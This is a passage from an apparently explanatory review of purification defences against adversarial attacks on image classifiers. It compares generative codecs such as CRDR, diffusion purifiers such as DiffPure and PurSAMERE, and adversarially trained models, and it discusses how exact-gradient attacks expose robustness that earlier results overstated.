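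One of their tests suggests that realism adds a little masking. The attacker ran the codec at its realistic setting but computed the gradient at a less realistic one. This left 21.2% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 24.3% when the gradient matched the setting in use. Against the plain setting, the matching gradient always gave the strongest attack. The pattern also held for MRIC and for CRDR in front of a vision transformer. The differences are only one to three percentage points, but a mismatched gradient shouldn't give a stronger attack if the matching one is fully informative.

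I would therefore treat the paper's claim of "inherent robustness" as a hypothesis. It has withstood one group's attacks, but nobody else appears to have published an attack on CRDR as a defence. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (2026) gives some reason for caution, because it found that the compression depth that looked most robust varied with the attack.

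### Realistic but wrong

If an attacker can push the latents far enough, a codec with perfect realism could decode the input into a perfectly natural picture of the wrong animal. That picture counts as realistic, and only the distortion term penalises it. The definition of realism therefore doesn't support the suggestion by Räber and colleagues that such a codec would be an ideal defence. They reason that it would return every input to the set of natural images and so eliminate the perturbation.

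*NIC-RobustBench* (2025) measured how far small perturbations degrade a codec's output and found generative codecs, including HiFiC, among the most vulnerable. It attributes this to their latents, which describe the image as a whole, so a small change can shift the entire reconstruction. According to *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* (2026), perturbations made for one codec may also work on others whose parameters the attacker has never seen. But a perturbation can damage the picture without changing its label. When an attack on CRDR's realistic setting aimed only to maximise distortion at 8/255, accuracy was still 49.4%.

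A more efficient codec may be worse at removing adversarial perturbations. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) compressed face images to between 512 and 1,024 bytes after attacks that didn't account for the compression. JPEG2000 removed the perturbations best in almost every test. The paper's own learned codecs were the weakest at 512 bytes once the perturbation budget reached 0.06. This may be because a codec that needs fewer bits for the face has more left to record the perturbation.

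### Classifiers trained on attacks

Adversarial training is the natural defense to compare against. Räber and colleagues tested the eleven ImageNet models that ranked highest in 2025 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, each with and without CRDR in its realistic setting. The last row repeats the ten-step result for an ordinary ResNet-50.

| Classifier | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
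|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven robust models alone | 75.9–81.5% | 58.0–70.7% | 38.8–51.1% |
| The same models behind CRDR | 73.5–80.1% | 52.2–66.8% | 32.6–46.0% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 behind CRDR | 62.0% | 36.1% | 24.4% |

Even the weakest of the eleven models scores much higher than the ordinary network with CRDR, on both clean and attacked images. The margin is approximate, because most of the eleven are larger and newer than a ResNet-50, and a longer or more varied attack would probably lower their scores too.

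Adding CRDR lowered the accuracy of all eleven adversarially trained models at every budget, by 4 to 6 points at 4/255. This is a problem for the claim about realism, because purification is supposed to add to whatever robustness the classifier already has. The researchers suggest two explanations without choosing between them. Compression may discard the features that robust models use, or the models may have become too specialised to images with either no noise or the noise that projected gradient descent produces. In either case, realism seems to compensate for a weakness of ordinary classifiers that adversarial training has already reduced.

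### Diffusion models as purifiers

Diffusion models generate more realistic images than these codecs do. The best-known purifier built on one, DiffPure, first mixes the attacked image x with Gaussian noise ξ,

$$x'=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\xi ,$$

and the model then removes the noise, inventing detail as it goes. A smaller α buries more of the perturbation but also more of the picture.

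Computing exact gradients through all the denoising steps takes a lot of memory, so early tests used approximations. DiffPure's original evaluation reported 70.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under perturbations of up to 8/255, and a better attack in *DiffAttack* (2023) reduced that to 46.9%. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) saved memory by recomputing each step when its gradient was needed. After 100 attack steps with exact gradients, accuracy was 41.8% on 510 CIFAR-10 images.

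DiffPure's accuracy with a ResNet-50 fell to 22% on 100 ImageNet images under a 50-step attack with a perturbation budget of 4/255. CRDR kept 23.3% with the same type of classifier, budget and number of steps. A sample of 100 has a standard error of about 4 points, so the difference is too small to show which is more robust. DiffPure had higher clean accuracy, at 77% compared with 62%, but diffusion is slow. The purifier from *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) took over an hour to process 100 images, while CRDR took 1.5 seconds on the same hardware.

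Diffusion purifiers also draw new noise for every image, which makes them hard to attack. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gave the attacker the random draws and concluded that the purifiers had mostly relied on this randomness to evade attacks and had little ability to remove a perturbation. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) dispute that purifiers return images to the set of natural images. The denoiser is a neural network, and an attacker with accurate gradients can steer what it generates.

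Kassis and colleagues tested DiffPure on ImageNet with a Wide ResNet, using the standard AutoAttack suite and a per-pixel limit of 4/255. Accuracy was 29.7% when eight purified copies voted on the label, and 12.1% when a single wrong copy counted as a failure. The lower figure is the relevant one if an attacker can keep resubmitting an image. They then replaced the per-pixel limit with a limit on perceived difference and made smooth, low-frequency changes. DiffPure's accuracy fell to zero with all three ImageNet classifiers they tried, even with voting. *TARO* (2026) reports the same collapse for standard diffusion purifiers on CIFAR-10, although accuracy with its own purifier stayed substantially higher.

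### A purifier without randomness

Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026), in *PurSAMERE*, keep the denoiser but fix the random draws, so an attacker gains nothing by learning them. Their method searches near the attacked image for a picture that the denoiser would leave almost unchanged. If D(y) is the denoiser's estimate of the clean image behind a noisy one y, the search minimises the expected reconstruction error

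$$R(x)=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb E_{\xi}\,\big\|x-D(x+\sigma\xi)\big\|^2 .$$

For an ideal denoiser and small σ, with p the probability density of images and n the number of pixel values, this is approximately

$$R(x)\approx n+\sigma^2\Big(\|\nabla\log p(x)\|^2+2\,\nabla^2\log p(x)\Big).$$

The first term in the brackets is smallest where the density is level, and the second favours places where it curves downwards, so together they move the search towards a peak in the density. Real denoisers make errors that can create false minima. To avoid narrow ones, each step computes its gradient at a nearby point where the error is worse.

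On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the method's accuracy was about 85% on clean images, 69.1% after 20 attack steps, and 67.9% after 200 steps on a subset of 1,000 images. These results can't be compared with DiffPure's 41.8% because the attacks differed. Hoang and colleagues used only the straight-through estimator, which treats the whole purifier as the identity function.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that this shortcut works on JPEG but not on diffusion because JPEG barely changes an image, while a diffusion purifier changes even clean images considerably. When Du and colleagues attacked DiffPure with the shortcut, its accuracy was 86%, more than twice its accuracy when they used exact gradients. Another purifier, which also searches for likely images, had 50% accuracy with the shortcut and 6% with exact gradients.

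The comparison table in *PurSAMERE* lists DiffPure at 42.2% as if the same shortcut had produced that number, but the figure comes from *ADBM* (2024), which criticised earlier tests for lacking full gradients or enough steps. Given the 86%, the 42.2% almost certainly comes from a stronger attack than the one used to test *PurSAMERE*.

An exact attack on *PurSAMERE* would need second derivatives, because it would have to differentiate through 232 rounds of search that each use a gradient. Kassis and colleagues dealt with a similar obstacle in MimicDiffusion, a purifier with a reported accuracy of 92.7% on CIFAR-10. Once they included the missing second derivatives, accuracy fell to 25.8% with voting and to 2.7% when a single misclassified copy counted as a failure.
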